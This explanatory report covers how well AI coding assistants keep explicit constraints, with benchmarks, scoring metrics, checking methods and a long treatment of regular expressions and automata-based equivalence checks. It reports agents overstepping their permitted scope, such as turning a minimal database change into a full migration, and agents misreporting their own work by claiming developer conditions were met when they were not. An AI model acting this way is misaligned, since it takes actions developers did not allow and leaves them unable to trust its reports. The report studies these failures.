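# How reliably AI coding assistants follow constraints, and what that does to productivity

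## What does it mean for a coding assistant to follow a constraint?

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Much of the training text is computer code, so the model can write code as well as prose. A coding assistant is any tool that uses a language model to write or change code. The simplest ones complete the line a programmer is typing; others answer questions in a chat window. A coding agent is an assistant that works in steps on its own. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and uses the results to choose what to do next. A harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the ordinary software that passes instructions to the model and carries out the edits and commands the model generates. Claude Code, Cline and OpenCode are harnesses.

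Agents of late 2026 are very capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that public models are quickly getting better at work that matters for AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that AI can rebuild entire programs without access to the original source code. However, the agents' judgment lags behind their abilities. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

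Developers usually want more than a program that works. Functional correctness means that code does its main task, and programmers mostly judge it by running tests. A constraint is an explicit requirement on how code must be written or behave, definite enough that someone can judge whether it was kept. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 Python tasks, includes an instruction that illustrates the difference. It asks for a web endpoint, an address to which an app can send requests, that registers new users. The code must check that the email address is well formed and that the password has at least 12 characters, and return error code 422 if either check fails. It must store passwords only as bcrypt hashes, scrambled forms from which an attacker cannot easily recover the original. It must also use two named libraries and send values to the database through parameterized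 queries, which stop an attacker from inserting database commands through a form field.

The model's code runs and uses the right libraries. It accepts a request, adds a row to the database with a parameterized query and reports success. A test that registers a user and looks for the new row would pass. But the code performs no validation, so it accepts a one-letter password. It also stores each password exactly as the user typed it, so anyone who got hold of the database could read every password in it.

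Gunnu and colleagues score this answer at two requirements out of four. But the instruction contains more than four. A successful reply should include the new user's number, and a duplicate registration should return error code 409. The code does neither. The number of constraints in a task therefore depends on how someone divides the text, so benchmark builders try to divide it into atomic requirements, each checkable with a single yes-or-no question.

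People can also disagree about which requirements count as constraints. One could argue that password validation is part of what a registration endpoint does, so leaving it out is an ordinary bug. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) makes roughly this distinction, counting technology choices, dependency restrictions and architectural patterns as constraints and treating functional requirements separately. Under that definition, a missing bcrypt hash still breaks a constraint, but a missing length check does not. Compliance figures from two benchmarks can differ just because the benchmarks define constraints differently.

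Expectations that nobody wrote into the request are another borderline case. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, distinguishes between violations of explicit instructions (13.0% of reports) and departures from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had already accepted (11.5%). An accepted plan is close to a constraint, though the user may never have stated it as one.

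### What constraints govern

| A constraint on | Example | Where a breach shows |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Return 0 for an empty matrix | In the output, when the code runs |
| Form | Explain each function in a comment | In the text of the code |
| Method | Sort without any built-in sorting function | In the text of the code, sometimes in its speed or memory use |
| Process | Reproduce the bug before changing anything | In the log of the agent's actions |

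Process constraints matter most for agents, because an agent takes actions before giving its answer. Gunnu and colleagues, who study single answers to single prompts, list 13 categories of constraint, nearly all of which concern the finished code. In contrast, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, built their list from real exchanges between developers and agents, and 55% of the 2,836 constraints in their benchmark concern testing, workflow or the permitted scope of changes. They warn that these proportions reflect how they generated the tasks and do not measure what developers ask for in general. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTAC-IFBench*, sort constraints into 18 types, including rules on which tools the agent may use, which files it may create or delete, and what record it must keep of its changes.

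A coding assistant can meet every requirement for the code and still break one for the process. For example, a developer might ask it to reproduce a bug before fixing it. If it skips that step, the reviewer has less evidence that it found the true cause, even if the fix is correct.

### How constraints fail

The simplest way to break a constraint is to leave out something it requires, as with the missing validation in the registration code. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on the kind of operational rules that software projects write down, and found that failures were concentrated on rules that demand an action. This may be partly because plain requirements make up 60% of the library they drew the rules from.

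Partial compliance is harder to spot. For example, a developer asks for a report of the changed files, the commands run and the test results, and the agent lists only the files. Zhu and colleagues classified 14.5% of about 20,000 failures as partial compliance, using a language model to label them after the fact. The category also includes doing the right steps in the wrong order, as when an agent is told to reproduce a bug before fixing it but does so afterwards.

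Overstepping means doing more than the developer allowed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer pushed back. In one session, the developer wanted a minimal database change that let a single column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Other agents took a question about the code as permission to rewrite it.

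Finally, an agent can follow a constraint at first and drop it later. The final code alone doesn't show whether the agent dropped the constraint or never followed it. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), an audit of 287 failed multi-turn sessions, assigns about a third of its failure labels to "forgotten requirement", meaning that something the user asked for earlier is missing from the submitted code. The label doesn't indicate whether an intermediate version met the requirement.

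An experiment in *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) distinguishes losing a constraint from never having followed it. A model writes a shopping-cart module. The experimenter then tells it to store all money as whole numbers of the smallest unit (cents, say), makes an unrelated request for the three most expensive items, and finally asks for the complete code. Only trials in which the model obeyed the money rule when it first received it count, so any breach at the end is a loss. A model can also lose one constraint while keeping another. In a debugging conversation described in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of its replies at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It still included a required incident number every time, so a user who checked only for the number would have missed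 the decline.

### Strict and soft satisfaction

On a benchmark whose tasks each carry one or more constraints, the soft satisfaction rate is the share of constraints the code satisfies on each task, averaged over all tasks. The strict satisfaction rate is the share of tasks on which the code satisfies every constraint.

$$\text{soft} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{m_1}{k_1} + \frac{m_2}{k_2} + \dots + \frac{m_N}{k_N}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{strict} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } m_i = k_i}{N}$$

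If the code breaks even one constraint, *m<sub>i</sub>* is smaller than *k<sub>i</sub>* and the task adds nothing to the strict rate. Under Gunnu and colleagues' scoring, the registration code gets 0.5 on the soft measure and 0 on the strict one.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CodeIF*, define the same two measures. Like Gunnu and colleagues, they abbreviate the strict rate as CSR, but Wen and colleagues use CSR for the soft rate, which they compute turn by turn. Zhu and colleagues pool the constraints from all tasks before calculating the share satisfied, so a task with many constraints counts for more than it does in the soft rate.

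The strict rate is usually more useful to someone who has to ship the code, because even a single breach has to be found and repaired. But it is crude, since a missing line in a report and a broken public interface both reduce a task's score to zero, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

The gap between how often a model keeps a single constraint and how often it keeps all of them widens quickly as constraints are added. Tasks in CIFE have seven constraints on average. If failures are independent, a model that keeps each of seven constraints 95% of the time keeps all seven 0.95<sup>7</sup> ≈ 70% of the time. At 90% each, it keeps all seven 0.90<sup>7</sup> ≈ 48% of the time. To keep all seven 90% of the time, it would have to keep each one about 98.5% of the time.

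Failures are independent if breaching one constraint doesn't change the chance of breaching another. Real failures may not be independent, and without that assumption the single-constraint rates give only a range for the strict rate. For example, if an assistant follows each of seven constraints on 95% of tasks, the strict rate can be anywhere from 65% to 95%. It is 65% if no two failures fall on the same task, because 7 × 5% = 35% of tasks then contain a breach. It is 95% if the failures always coincide, because only 5% of tasks then contain one.

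Constraint failures tend to occur together. On harder tasks, a model that has trouble with the main problem may miss several requirements at once. Some constraints also depend on others. For example, code that never checks a password's length cannot return the right error for a short one. Yan and colleagues account for this with another metric, which counts a constraint as followed only if the code also follows the ones it depends on. But other constraints conflict, such as a tight limit on length and a demand for full comments, so following one makes breaking the other more likely.

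The published scores suggest that failures cluster strongly in the same tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, the best system, the model Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, passed 69.0% of all checklist items, and tasks averaged 9.6 items. If failures were independent and equally likely on every item, about 3% of tasks would pass every item, but 19.0% did. The gap is smaller for GPT-4o in CIFE, where its soft rate of 92.4% would imply a strict rate near 58% and the measured rate was 65.6%. Some of the excess arises because checklists vary in length and short ones are easier to pass in full, and because some of Zhu and colleagues' items recheck other items by design. Even so, a strict rate can't be safely calculated from a soft one and has to be counted directly.

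Constraints also differ in difficulty, and largely the same ones are hard for different models. Huang and colleagues compared each model's pass rates, rule by rule, with the average of all 12 models and found a mean correlation of 0.80. A developer who gives the same task to a second model should expect it to fail many of the same rules.

### Three ways of checking

Tests run the code on selected inputs and compare the output with the expected result. They suit constraints on behaviour, but they miss violations that occur only on untested inputs or that leave the tested output unchanged. A test of the registration endpoint could catch the missing validation if its writer included a short password. It would not catch the plain-text storage unless it also checked the database.

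Static checks examine code without running it. A script can count lines, look for a forbidden library or compare names with a required pattern, and similar fixed rules can be applied to the list of changed files or the log of an agent's commands. Such a check gives the same answer every time, but it detects only what its author wrote it to look for. Code that imports bcrypt and then stores the password unhashed would pass a check for the import. Zhu and colleagues note a similar limit in their own rules for the order of actions, which can confirm that one command came before another but not that the agent understood why it should. Scripts can also make mistakes in what they do check. Wen and colleagues had a language model write their checking scripts and compared the verdicts with those of human annotators. The two agreed on 92.1% of items, about the same as for the model-based judges in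 that benchmark.

Many constraints fit neither method. Checking whether a comment explains a function clearly, or whether a report accurately describes what the agent did, takes some reading. For these constraints, researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the constraint and the evidence and returns a verdict. Researchers rely heavily on judges. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, fixed checks decide 13.3% of verdicts, and a judge is involved in nearly all the rest. Judges agree with people fairly well. Gunnu and colleagues measured agreement between their judge and human annotators at 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.84.

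Zhu and colleagues compared their judge with five engineers on 480 items and found 89.4% raw agreement, with the weakest results on questions of order and priority. In 41.2% of the disagreements, the judge tended to pass work that met only part of the condition. In another 26.7% it accepted steps in the wrong order, and in 19.4% it too readily accepted an agent's claim to have complied. All three patterns are lenient, so compliance rates based on judges' verdicts are more likely to be too high than too low on constraints of these kinds. Strict rates are especially sensitive to these errors because they require every verdict on a list to be right. If disagreements were independent, 89.4% agreement per item would mean that the judge and engineers agreed on all of a seven-item list only 46% of the time.

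Asking the assistant whether it complied is a poor substitute for any of these methods. Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported the state of their own work in 22.58% of the episodes studied. In more than a quarter of those episodes, the agent said a condition set by the developer had been met when the conversation showed it had not.

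## Why are regular expressions a demanding test?

Tests, scripts and LLM judges all let some broken constraints through. For one kind of code, though, a program can usually decide with certainty whether two answers behave the same way. A regular expression (regex) is a compact pattern that describes a set of strings, where a string is any sequence of characters. Programmers use regexes to search text and to validate input such as postcodes or order numbers. More than a third of Python and JavaScript projects contain them, according to Çakar, Burmane and colleagues (2025), in *Is Reuse All You Need?*

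Regular expressions are a demanding test because all the requirements usually have to fit in a single line, where one wrong character can break a rule without any visible sign.

### The notation

Most characters in a regex are literals, which stand for themselves, so `cat` matches "cat". Square brackets form a character class, which matches one character from a list or range. For example, `[a-z]` matches a lower-case English letter, and `[a-z0-9-]` matches a lower-case English letter, a digit or a hyphen. A dot matches any character except a line break. Repetition marks apply to whatever comes just before them: `*` means zero or more times, `+` one or more, `?` zero or one, and `{3,16}` between 3 and 16. A vertical bar separates alternatives, as in `cat|dog`, and parentheses group parts of the pattern.

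Anchors match positions, not characters. The anchor `^` matches the start of the string, and `$` matches the end. Without them, a search for `cat` also finds a match in "concatenate".

A lookahead checks what comes next without moving forward. In Python's *re* module, `Isaac (?=Asimov)` matches "Isaac " only where "Asimov" follows, and `Isaac (?!Asimov)` matches it only where "Asimov" does not follow. After the check, matching resumes from the same position, so several lookaheads in a row can all check the same text.

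Suppose a developer asks for a regex that validates usernames. A username has 3 to 16 characters, all of them lower-case letters, digits or hyphens. It starts with a letter, does not end in a hyphen, has no double hyphen and contains a digit. This pattern is correct:

```
^(?=.{3,16}$)(?=.*[0-9])(?!.*--)[a-z][a-z0-9-]*[a-z0-9]$
```

| Piece | Requirement |
|---|---|
| `^` | Start at the beginning of the string |
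| `(?=.{3,16}$)` | Between 3 and 16 characters lie ahead, then the end |
| `(?=.*[0-9])` | There is a digit somewhere ahead |
| `(?!.*--)` | There is no double hyphen anywhere ahead |
| `[a-z]` | The first character is a letter |
| `[a-z0-9-]*` | Any number of letters, digits and hyphens follow |
| `[a-z0-9]` | The last character is a letter or digit |
| `$` | The string ends here |

No separate part of the expression bans a final hyphen. The ban depends on the last character class leaving out the hyphen, which the class before it includes, so adding a hyphen to the last class would remove the rule.

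### Constraints as intersections

Each rule for usernames defines a set of strings. A valid username has to belong to all of these sets, so the correct pattern describes their intersection. In ordinary code, a developer can add a rule by writing another `if` statement. Classical regex notation has no equivalent, because it has an operator for "or" (the vertical bar) but none for "and".

Varatalu, Veanes and Ernits (2024), in *RE#*, built a regex engine (the software that runs patterns) with the missing operators, `&` for "and" and `~` for "not". In their notation, the username rules can stand side by side. Here `[^-]` means any character except a hyphen, and the pattern has to match the whole string:

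```
(.{3,16})&([a-z0-9-]*)&([a-z].*)&(.*[^-])&(.*[0-9].*)&~(.*--.*)
```

A reader can check this pattern one rule at a time. Most engines don't support it, so the author has to merge the rules. Without lookaheads, all of them except the length limit fit into this:

```
^[a-z]+(-[a-z]+)*-?[0-9][a-z0-9]*(-[a-z0-9]+)*$
```

The part before `[0-9]` matches everything up to the first digit, and the part after it matches what may follow that digit. The pattern rules out double hyphens only indirectly, by requiring a letter or digit after every hyphen. Adding the length limit is even harder, because a count such as `{3,16}` applies to a single piece of the pattern, and several pieces together determine the username's length.

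Merged patterns can also become very long. Varatalu and colleagues give the example of a password that needs a lower-case letter, a capital, a digit and a special character. Without lookaheads or `&`, the pattern's length grows factorially with the number of such requirements. Intuitively, this is because the required characters can first appear in any order, and four kinds have 24 possible orders while five have 120. Gelade and Neven (2008), in *Succinctness of the Complement and Intersection of Regular Expressions*, proved that in the worst case the merged pattern is exponentially longer than the originals, or doubly exponentially longer if the number of patterns is not fixed in advance.

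Usernames of at most 16 characters form a finite set, which makes their patterns easier to merge. *Regular expression length via arithmetic formula complexity (2020)* gives a bound of *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup> for merging two patterns of this kind, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Everyday validation is therefore probably easier than the worst cases suggest. Still, the rules are already hard to find in the merged username pattern, even though it is short.

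The usual workaround is to chain lookaheads, each of which acts as an "and". Programmers often want this kind of intersection. iev.ee's *what 262,715 regex questions on stack overflow haven't answered* counts two requests for it among the 15 top regex questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. But a lookahead and the main pattern may not cover the same stretch of text, as *Derivative Based Extended Regular Expression Matching Supporting Intersection, Complement and Lookarounds* (2023) points out. For example, suppose a developer removes the anchors and the length check from the username pattern to find usernames inside longer messages. In "bob met ann at 9", the pattern now matches "bob", which contains no digit, because the digit lookahead finds the 9 at the end of the sentence.

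### A missing rule that tests do not find

Suppose a coding assistant returns the username pattern without `(?!.*--)`. The developer has written a reasonable set of tests, which covers every rule in the request:

| Test string | Reason for including it | Correct result | Faulty pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ab1` | Shortest length allowed | Accept | Accept |
| `web-dev-2` | Two separate hyphens | Accept | Accept |
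| `abcdefghijklmno1` | 16 characters | Accept | Accept |
| `a1` | Too short | Reject | Reject |
| `abcdefghijklmnop1` | 17 characters | Reject | Reject |
| `1abc` | Starts with a digit | Reject | Reject |
| `abc1-` | Ends in a hyphen | Reject | Reject |
| `abcd` | No digit | Reject | Reject |
| `Abc1` | Capital letter | Reject | Reject |
| `web--dev` | Double hyphen | Reject | Reject |

The faulty pattern passes all ten, including the test for double hyphens. It passes that test only because "web--dev" also breaks another rule by containing no digit. But it accepts "a--1", which breaks only the double-hyphen rule.

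Random testing offers limited help. *Lost in Translation?* (2025) describes a system that converts regexes into another pattern language and checks each conversion on random strings, some that the original regex matches and some that it does not. The matching strings cannot expose the missing hyphen rule, since none of them contains a double hyphen, as in "web--dev". Most of the non-matching strings break several rules at once, so the faulty pattern rejects them too. Drawing strings from the faulty pattern would work better, but slowly. Only about 1 in 3,000 of the four-character strings it accepts has a double hyphen, and at 16 characters the share is still below 1 in 100. *Lost in Translation?* acknowledges that its tests provide evidence of equivalence but cannot prove it.

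### The same pattern in another language

A pattern can also be right in one programming language and wrong in another. In Python, `$` matches at the end of the string and also just before a newline at the end. With Python's ordinary search function, the username pattern therefore accepts "ab1" followed by a newline, while in JavaScript it rejects the same string. An unwanted newline can cause harm later, for instance by splitting one log entry into two.

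The Open Source Security Foundation's *Correctly Using Regular Expressions for Secure Input Validation* traces the difference to Perl. Perl keeps the newline when it reads a line of text, so its designers let `$` match before a final newline. A widely used library copied Perl's notation and carried the change into many other languages. PHP, .NET and Ruby now share the permissive `$`, while Go and Rust keep the strict one. Ruby also applies both anchors to every line, so there the username pattern accepts any text that has a valid username on a line of its own.

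In Python, the fix is to use `fullmatch`, which requires the pattern to match the entire string, or to replace the last `$` with `\Z`. Most other languages write this strict anchor as `\z`, and OpenSSF reports that Python's developers decided in 2025 to support that spelling too.

The meaning of the digit shorthand `\d` also varies. In JavaScript it matches only `[0-9]`, but in .NET it also matches digits from other scripts. If the username pattern used `\d` in place of `0-9` throughout, the .NET version would accept a name containing a digit from the Arabic script. In a 2019 survey that OpenSSF cites, 47% of developers wrongly believed that regex notation is the same everywhere. A request for a regex is therefore incomplete unless it names the language, and the answer can't be fully judged without that information.

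### The equivalence check

If a correct pattern is available, a program can compare an assistant's answer with it. Comparing the text of the two patterns doesn't work, because different patterns can describe the same set of strings. *Query4Regex* (Hahn and Han, 2026) notes that `a|b` and `b|a` are equivalent. Similarly, the username pattern would accept exactly the same usernames if the length lookahead were dropped and the middle piece written as `[a-z0-9-]{1,14}`, since the first and last characters add two to the length.

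The equivalence check compares the sets themselves. It uses deterministic finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of states. An automaton starts in one state, and each character it reads determines its next state. It accepts a string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. By Kleene's theorem, every classical regex has an automaton that accepts exactly the same strings.

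The check starts by building an automaton for each pattern. For the usernames, a state has to record the number of characters so far, whether there has been a digit, and whether the last character was a hyphen. About 60 states are enough, including a dead end for strings that have already broken a rule and can't become valid whatever characters follow.

The program then runs both automata side by side on the same input. University of Illinois' *Combining DFAs and Regular Languages* describes the construction, in which each state of the combined machine is a pair of states, one from each automaton. The choice of accepting pairs determines which strings the machine accepts. If a pair accepts only when both members do, the machine accepts the intersection of the two sets. For the equivalence check, a pair accepts when exactly one member does, so the machine accepts the symmetric difference,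 the set of strings that match only one of the two patterns.

Finally, the program searches outward from the starting pair, trying shorter strings before longer ones. If it can reach no accepting pair, the symmetric difference is empty and the patterns are equivalent. Otherwise, the path to the first accepting pair spells out a shortest string on which they differ. For the correct username pattern and the one without the hyphen rule, one such path is:

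| Read so far | Correct automaton | Faulty automaton | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Reject | Reject | No |
| `a` | Reject: too short, no digit | Reject: too short, no digit | No |
| `a-` | Reject: also ends in a hyphen | Reject: also ends in a hyphen | No |
| `a--` | Reject for good: dead end | Reject: no digit, ends in a hyphen | No |
| `a--1` | Reject: dead end | Accept | Yes |

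No shorter string would work, because a double hyphen needs a letter before it and a digit after it. The check quickly finds the test case that the developer missed. It is also exhaustive. The rules allow more than 10<sup>24</sup> usernames, far too many to try individually, but two 60-state automata have at most 3,600 pairs of states. The same argument works for infinite sets of strings, since the number of pairs is still finite.

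Martens (2023) explains in *Deciding minimal distinguishing DFAs is NP-complete* that finding a shortest distinguishing string takes polynomial time in the size of the automata. Building the automata is sometimes the slow step. In *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages*, Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009) give a family of short patterns whose automata grow exponentially. These patterns require an "a" at a fixed distance from the end of the string, and each extra character of distance roughly doubles the number of states. Deciding whether two regexes are equivalent is PSPACE-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every input, but the username patterns are far from this worst case.

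Lookaheads complicate the check. The three in the username pattern are easy to handle because they all stand at the start and the pattern runs to the end of the string. The program turns each into its own automaton, swaps accepting and non-accepting states for the negative one, and then intersects them with the rest of the pattern. A lookahead in the middle of a pattern is harder because it can apply from many positions. RegexSolver, a library that compares regexes, returns an error on any lookahead, so its users have to write the conditions as separate patterns and intersect them. RE#'s *resharp 0.5.3* builds lookaheads directly into the automaton.

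Backreferences are a more serious obstacle. A backreference such as `\1` matches whatever text an earlier group in parentheses matched, so `(.+) \1` accepts "the the" and "55 55" but not "the cat". To check the second half, an automaton would have to remember the first, which can be any length, and it can't do that with a fixed number of states. For this reason refa, another regex library, will never support backreferences, according to its documentation. With a length limit, an automaton is possible in principle, but it would need a separate state for each possible first half. For a rule that a username must be the same text twice with a hyphen between, that means tens of billions of states.

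Hahn and Han used the equivalence check to grade language models on regex tasks, which the models often failed. Their benchmark leaves out lookaheads and backreferences, and they cite surveys in which fewer than 5% of real-world regexes contain such features. However, a developer who wants to combine several rules in one pattern is especially likely to need lookaheads, so the benchmark omits some of the cases that matter most for testing whether models follow constraints.

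### Accepting too much and accepting too little

A pattern can be wrong in two ways. It over-accepts if it accepts strings that the rules forbid, as the username pattern does without its hyphen lookahead. It under-accepts if it rejects strings that the rules allow. For example, if an assistant misreads "no double hyphen" as "no more than one hyphen" and writes `(?!.*-.*-)`, the pattern rejects the valid username "a-b-1".

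One mistake can make a pattern both reject valid names and accept invalid ones. If the assistant drops the length lookahead and copies the requested limits of 3 and 16 into the middle part of the pattern, it gets `[a-z][a-z0-9-]{3,16}[a-z0-9]`. The first and last characters add two to the length, so the pattern matches names of 5 to 18 characters. It rejects "ab1", which is valid, and accepts names of 17 or 18 characters, which are too long.

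A small change to the equivalence check separates the two kinds of error. UC Irvine's *Regular Language Equivalence and DFA Minimization* shows how to test whether one set of strings contains another. A pair of states counts as accepting only if the first automaton accepts and the second does not. If the assistant's pattern comes first and the reference second, any string the search finds is an over-acceptance, and reversing the order finds under-acceptances instead.

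Çakar and colleagues note that a pattern that is too liberal can let malicious input through, while one that is too conservative blocks legitimate users. Under-acceptance, the second error, is probably easier to discover, because a person may complain when the site refuses a valid username, but nobody complains about a bad string that got through. A test suite made up mostly of valid examples has the same bias, because valid examples can detect only under-acceptance.

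All of this depends on having the right reference pattern, which someone has to derive from a request in words. *LLMs and regular expressions* describes a programmer's attempts to get a regex from three language models. The hardest part was saying what the pattern should match, and some of the output fitted the request but not what the programmer meant. Even the username rules are ambiguous. They allow "lower-case letters", which the reference pattern limits to a to z. An assistant that also allowed é would fail the equivalence check, although a French developer might have wanted that.

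## How often do models get regular expressions wrong?

Published error rates range from almost zero to more than 80%. The studies differ in their tasks and grading methods as well as in the models they test. The strictest grading method is the equivalence check, which Hahn and Han's benchmark, Query4Regex, applies to tasks in which every step is known in advance.

### Transforming patterns step by step

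Hahn and Han gave each model one or more short, randomly generated regexes and told it how to transform them. The instructions use six operations. Four are easy to write in ordinary notation: union (either pattern), concatenation (one pattern after the other), star (any number of repetitions) and bounded repetition (a set number of them). Intersection and complement (the strings that a pattern does not match) are harder because classical notation has no symbols for them. Of the 1,000 tasks, 671 involve one operation, 182 involve two and 147 involve three.

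The six models are Phi-4, gemma-3, Llama-3.3, Phi-4-reasoning and two sizes of gpt-oss, all open models that anyone can download. The last three are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model received the instructions in prose and in a formal notation, with and without five solved examples in the prompt. Scores ranged from 13.5% to 29.2% correct. Phi-4-reasoning scored highest, when given formal instructions and examples. Of its 1,000 answers, 292 were correct and 169 were valid regexes with the wrong meaning. The grading software could not read the other 539 as regexes. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, is more than eight times the size of Phi-4-reasoning and did about equally well, with 283 correct, 170 wrong in meaning and 547 unreadable.

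Accuracy falls steeply as the number of operations rises. These are the results for Phi-4-reasoning in its best setting:

| Operations | Tasks | Answers that parsed | Correct answers | Correct, as share of all | Correct, as share of parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 671 | 335 | 237 | 35% | 71% |
| 2 | 182 | 77 | 36 | 20% | 47% |
| 3 | 147 | 49 | 19 | 13% | 39% |

The fall is roughly what we would expect if the model failed on each operation independently. A model that gets a single operation right 71% of the time would then get three right 0.71<sup>3</sup> ≈ 36% of the time. The measured figure is 39%, though it is based on only 49 answers. In one of the worse settings, with prose instructions and no examples, the smaller gpt-oss model solved 18% of the two-operation tasks and none of the 147 three-operation tasks.

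Hahn and Han describe two common semantic errors, one of which is applying an operation to the wrong part of the pattern. For example, a model that has to join `a` and `b` and then repeat the result should write `(ab)*`. If it writes `ab*`, the star repeats only the "b", so the pattern accepts "abbb" but not "abab".

The other error is skipping the last operation. For example, the instruction might call for the union of two patterns and then the intersection of the result with a third, and the model stops after the union. This is very close to dropping a constraint, because an intersection can only remove strings, and a pattern without it accepts strings it should reject. Hahn and Han say that models sometimes do this, but they give no count.

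### Answers that do not parse

In every setting, more than half of each model's answers failed to parse. Capable models seem unlikely to write invalid regexes that often, and the figures suggest that something other than skill is involved. With formal instructions and five examples, each of the six models produced between 317 and 335 single-operation answers that parsed, out of 671, but the share of those answers that were correct ranged from 46% to 71%.

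Two other experiments got valid regexes far more often from some of the same models. Jin, Hahn and Han (2026), in *A Regex Minimization Benchmark*, had models shorten regexes, and Llama-3.3 wrote invalid ones in about 8–10% of cases, compared with about 57% in Query4Regex. They explained the notation in the prompt, told the model not to use programmers' shorthand, and cleaned up the answers before checking them. Kneisel, Schmellenkamp and colleagues (2026), in *NILE*, had gpt-oss-120b turn students' descriptions into regexes. It got 96% right in one set and 83% in another, so at least that many must have parsed, compared with 45–48% in Query4Regex.

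A mismatch of notation would explain much of this. Hahn and Han ran their checks with Pyformlang, a Python library for automata and formal languages. Its documentation page *Regular Expression* describes two notations. In the textbook one, `+` means "or", so `a+` is an "or" with nothing on its right-hand side, though a programmer would read it as "one or more a's". The other is closer to Python and adds character classes, `?`, counts such as `{3,16}` and the usual meaning of `+`. The page lists no lookaheads and no symbol for intersection or complement in either notation. A model that used `&` or a lookahead for an intersection could therefore have had the right idea and still failed. Hahn and Han don't say which notation their grader accepted, or whether the prompt told the models about it.

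Notation is probably not the only cause. If the benchmark draws its six operations equally often, intersection and complement make up only a third of the single-operation tasks, but about half of all single-operation tasks produced unparsable answers. Merged patterns can also be long and full of nested parentheses, and one missing bracket makes the whole pattern invalid. Hahn and Han also ran the models in a compressed form to save memory, which can reduce accuracy somewhat. The best test would be to read the rejected answers and see whether the same tasks failed for every model.

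Until someone does that, the 29% is best treated as a lower bound on what Phi-4-reasoning could do on these tasks. Counting only parsed answers gives 63%, but that is probably too high, because answers to easier tasks parsed more often. Half of the single-operation answers parsed, compared with only a third of the three-operation ones.

### Prose and formal instructions

The formal instructions in Query4Regex give every intermediate result a name. For example, the instruction to join two patterns and repeat the combined pattern is `CONCAT(r1,r2) -> o1; STAR(o1) -> out`. The prose version may use "it" or "the result" instead, so the model must infer what the next operation applies to.

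Hahn and Han report that the formal version raised accuracy by an average of 6.74 percentage points. That figure covers only the answers that parsed. Over all answers, the average gain is about 4 points, and it comes almost entirely from the reasoning models. With five examples in the prompt, all three reasoning models gained between 8 and 12 points. Phi-4 and gemma-3 each lost about 3, and Llama-3.3 gained less than 2. A precise specification seems to help mainly when the model also works through the steps, though six models are too few to be sure.

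### Regexes from descriptions

Developers usually describe the strings they want and rarely ask for the star of a concatenation. Kneisel and colleagues tested something closer to such descriptions. They collected 2,280 German descriptions, written by students, of 11 sets of strings. Regexes can express six of these sets. One of the six consists of strings with an even number of a's followed by an odd number of b's, and a correct regex for it is `(aa)*b(bb)*`. The model had to translate what the student wrote, even if the student had misdescribed the set.

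Kneisel and colleagues designed their prompts using three of the six sets. On those three, gpt-oss-120b wrote a regex with the right meaning for 95.8% of descriptions. On the other three, which the researchers hadn't looked at beforehand, it did so for 82.7%. They note that accuracy depends strongly on the set, so the new ones may have been harder.

The prompt also required the regex to follow the structure of the student's sentence, so that a teaching program could point to the phrase that was wrong. Only 54% of the regexes in the first group and 18% in the second met both requirements. For example, a student may write that every "a" has a "b" directly after it. For strings of a, b and c, the regex `(b|c|ab)*` is correct, but no part of it corresponds to "every" or "after".

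Regex notation causes many of these errors. Kneisel and colleagues designed a language, NILE, that has equivalents for words such as "and", "not" and "every". When the same model wrote in NILE, which it had learned only from 62 examples in the prompt, it met both requirements for 95.5% of descriptions in the first group and 81.0% in the second.

Requests from working programmers are messier than classroom exercises. For *Re(gEx|DoS)Eval*, Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 762 descriptions from RegExLib, a website where programmers share patterns, and added test strings so that most problems had at least 25. When the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo gave one answer per problem, it had a 33% chance of passing all the tests. With ten answers per problem, at least one passed them all on 53% of problems.

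Only 10–12% of single answers were equivalent to the reference pattern. Some of the answers that passed the tests must have contained mistakes that the 25 strings did not reveal. Others were reasonable readings of a vague request. As Siddiq and colleagues point out, someone who asks for a pattern that detects IP addresses may be thinking only of the older format, IPv4. A pattern that also accepts the newer one, IPv6, does what the request says but fails the equivalence check. The true success rate was therefore probably between the equivalence rate and the test pass rate.

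### Regexes from examples

A developer can also give a model examples of strings to accept and reject instead of a description. Çakar and colleagues built such tasks by recording the strings that Java, JavaScript and Python packages compared with their regexes while running, and added more tasks from RegExLib. Nine language models attempted a sample of 11,042 tasks. For each task, a model received only the example strings and wrote a strict pattern, a loose one and one in between. If these failed, it received the errors and had up to three chances to correct them.

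The best model was o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On full-match tasks, where the pattern must cover the whole string, its patterns classified 97.1% of the test strings correctly on average. On partial-match tasks, where the pattern must pick the right piece out of a longer text, the figure was 74.9%. All nine models did worse on partial-match tasks.

These percentages are shares of strings, so they are closer to a soft satisfaction rate than a strict one. The share of tasks on which a pattern got every string right can't be higher than the average, and is probably lower. Çakar and colleagues report that the three patterns together averaged above 95% on 95.3% of full-match tasks and 63.6% of partial-match tasks.

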